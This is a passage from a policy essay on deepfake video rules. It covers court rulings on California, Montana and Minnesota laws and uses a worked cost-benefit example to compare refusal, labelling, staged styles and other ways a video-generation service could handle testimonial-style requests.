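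Mendez also found the law vague, because whether a video harms a candidate's prospects depends on who watches it. The state's lawyer wouldn't say whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the case. The law was also one-sided, punishing fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. EPIC's *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) defended the law and compared it with bans on impersonating officials. According to Mendez, even EPIC conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly".

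California allowed parody with a disclaimer, which Mendez said "would kill the joke", but the disclaimer he was judging was unusually intrusive. Techdirt's *Court Quickly Rejects California's Deepfake Law As Blatantly Unconstitutional* quotes his earlier order, which says the disclaimer had to stay up for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest text on screen. In many videos it would have filled the picture. Mendez also objected that the state was forcing people to say something, and a smaller disclaimer wouldn't fix that.

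He was too optimistic about some of the alternatives. His ruling relies partly on an expert's evidence that Grok and Community Notes, the corrections that X users add to posts, were already helping to flag misinformation. A few months later, Grok's replies to users described the weeping Ukrainian soldier as real.

Mendez also struck down AB 2655, but on different grounds. He held that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Legal Newsline reported that he left the free-speech question open. California appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in March 2026. Section 230 covers content that other people provide, so it may not protect a company whose own model makes the video.

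Courts elsewhere have also been sceptical of rules for political speech. In September 2026 a federal judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content was probably unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). A narrower Minnesota law lets the state seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use a tool that makes deepfake nudes (Kosseff, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026). A federal judge refused a request from Elon Musk's company xAI to block that law, and an appeals court is reviewing the case. Like the proposal, the Minnesota law makes the toolmaker responsible, but for harm to identifiable people rather than a general risk of deception.

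None of these rulings stops a company from setting its own rules, because the First Amendment restricts governments. In an article by Ashley Belanger, the legal scholar Kosseff praised Mendez's 2024 order for recognising that government regulation was not the right answer to deepfakes. But a company's rules can have all the faults that Mendez found in AB 2839, and a satirist whose request is refused can't challenge the company's filter in court as they could challenge a law. The rulings are therefore useful to developers as advice to define their subjects narrowly, treat flattering and damaging fakes alike, and try a milder measure before refusing a request.

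### Seven ways to handle a request

A developer could combine several of these options.

| Option | Effect on a deceptive request | Cost to a legitimate user |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | The usual checks stop it only if it breaks another rule | None |
| Refusal | The user has to give up or go elsewhere | The whole clip, unless another service will make it |
| Question about purpose | Some casual users give up and others lie | A short delay and some loss of privacy |
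| Conspicuous mark inside the frame | Many viewers get a warning even after a repost | A less attractive or less immersive picture |
| Visibly staged style | Viewers can see that the clip isn't a recording | No found-footage drama or close parody |
| Limits on named current events | The user can't get a realistic clip of that event | Less topical satire and reconstruction |
| Later review of accounts | The company can stop people who make many similar clips | Nothing at first, but the company keeps and examines records |

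Developers would be right to treat these requests like any others if the format had no effect on what viewers believe. This approach also means nobody has to decide what is sensitive. It is reasonable given how little evidence there is, but an entirely false clip passes every check if it contains no gore or offensive language.

Asking users why they want a video can help developers spot misuse later, even though a deceiver can lie. If someone says a clip is for a film course and then requests forty videos of weeping soldiers, the company has reason to look more closely. Honest users in dangerous places may not want to explain themselves to an American or Chinese company, so developers should make the question optional for them, or at least not ask for names.

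A mark inside the frame helps most when it corrects the false impression the format creates. In a bodycam drama, the word "fiction" could appear where viewers expect the police timestamp. A plain word also works for people who wouldn't recognise a company's logo. Such a mark won't help everyone, since Clark and Lewandowsky found that a video can influence even people who say it is fake.

A visibly staged style goes further than a label, because viewers don't have to notice or read anything. The developer could generate the same words and events as animation, or with theatrical lighting and scenery. It should tell users about the change and let them decide whether they still want the clip. If users discover the change only afterwards, the honest ones will be annoyed and won't learn what the rule is.

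Limits on named current events avoid much of the vagueness, since a developer can publish a list and remove an entry when the event is over. In March 2026 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, ruled on an AI-generated video that purported to show missile damage in Haifa during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. If that war had been on a developer's list, the limit would have covered requests for such a clip during the war. Such limits wouldn't cover the nurse in an unnamed hospital, and developers would have to update their lists quickly, because fakes about the killing of Renee Good appeared within days.

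Reviewing accounts after videos are made works best against people who repeatedly make the same tearful scene, but it comes too late to stop a single fake posted on the morning of an election.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that a service gets 1,000,000 requests, of which 20,000 combine a testimonial format with a sensitive subject. Of these, 1,000 are deceptive and 19,000 are legitimate. A filter catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones:

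1,000 × 0.90 = 900 deceptive requests stopped

19,000 × 0.10 = 1,900 legitimate requests blocked

Only 900 of the 2,800 flagged requests, or 32%, are deceptive. If the service refuses them all, about two-thirds of its refusals are mistakes, and 100 deceptive requests still get through. This filter is hypothetical, but the first Sora's election filter made mistakes on a similar scale, and a filter that has to classify requests by the user's purpose would probably do worse.

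Whether this is a good bargain depends on what the mistakes cost. Count the loss from one wrongful refusal as 1 unit, and suppose that a deceptive clip does 5 units of harm on average. Suppose also that half of the deceivers make their clip elsewhere after a refusal, so that refusing prevents half of the harm. A conspicuous mark prevents only 30%, because some deceivers go elsewhere and some viewers ignore it, but it costs a legitimate user just 0.1 units. The net benefits for the flagged requests are then:

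Refusal: 900 × 0.5 × 5 − 1,900 × 1 = 2,250 − 1,900 = 350

Mark: 900 × 0.3 × 5 − 1,900 × 0.1 = 1,350 − 190 = 1,160

Refusal prevents 900 more units of harm than the mark, but it places 1,710 more units of burden on legitimate users, so the mark is the better choice. Without the filter, marking all 20,000 clips would prevent 1,500 units of harm but impose a burden of 1,900, so the service would need a less intrusive mark or a filter to decide which clips to mark.

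Refusal becomes better when the harm from each deceptive clip, D, is large enough:

900 × (0.5 − 0.3) × D > 1,900 × (1 − 0.1), which gives D > 9.5

A video telling people in the path of a flood to stay at home could easily do that much harm. Refusal is also a better choice when more of the requests are deceptive. If 10,000 of the 20,000 requests were deceptive, the same filter would stop 9,000 of them and block 1,000 legitimate ones, and refusal would be better for any clip that did more than 0.5 units of harm.

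The result depends just as much on what deceivers do after a refusal. If 70% of them went elsewhere, refusing would prevent no more harm than the mark does, and the mark would be better however harmful the clips were. A developer can't easily find out how many would go elsewhere, but it could at least test how many viewers notice its marks.

### Four requests

A user might ask for a video of a soldier making a tearful plea from a battle that is still going on. Fakes of this kind are common, soldiers' families may act on them, and few honest projects need a realistic version during the fighting. The harm and the share of deceptive requests are both probably high, so refusing the realistic version makes sense. The developer could offer an animated scene or a battle in an invented war instead. It should apply the same limit to both armies, and to soldiers who boast of victory as well as those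 who weep. The limit would also hinder a playwright with a serious script about the battle, which is a reason to lift it when the battle is over.

A vlog set in a plague year needs no special handling, because viewers already know it isn't a recording. But the subject can still be dangerous. In the fourteenth century, people accused Jews of causing the plague by poisoning wells, and murdered thousands of them. A vlog in which a cheerful townsman repeats the accusation as fact should fail the ordinary check for hate, whatever its format.

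A fictional bodycam drama is a more difficult case. Viewers can't tell from the picture that the arrest is invented, and other accounts may repost it as news, as they did with Bodycam Declassified's clips. But police dramas are an old and legitimate genre, and film-makers have artistic reasons to use the bodycam view. The developer could make the clip with the word "fiction" in place of the timestamp, and with an invented police force on the uniforms, because viewers of the Korean clips complained to the real police. A professional production may need a picture without the "fiction" label. The developer could supply one to a customer who accepts responsibility for labelling the finished film, much as the Chinese rules allow, though this would favour established companies over a student with the same idea.

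The last user wants to disguise a refugee who has described a real escape. The usual "AI-generated" label could do harm here because viewers may think nobody gave this account, when the model has only replaced the face and voice. "Face changed to protect the speaker" would be accurate, but someone faking testimony would want that label too. The developer can tell whether the user uploaded a recording or only typed a description, so it could reserve this label for uploaded recordings. It still couldn't tell whether the person in the recording was a refugee or an actor.

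Refusal is the worst option because it would leave the refugee with a blurred face or no film. A developer that asks about the purpose should be careful, because the answer might identify the person the disguise is meant to protect. Uploading the footage could also identify the refugee, since it puts their real face on a company's servers. A human rights group may therefore do better to run an open-weight model on its own computer, where the developer doesn't decide whether to allow the request.
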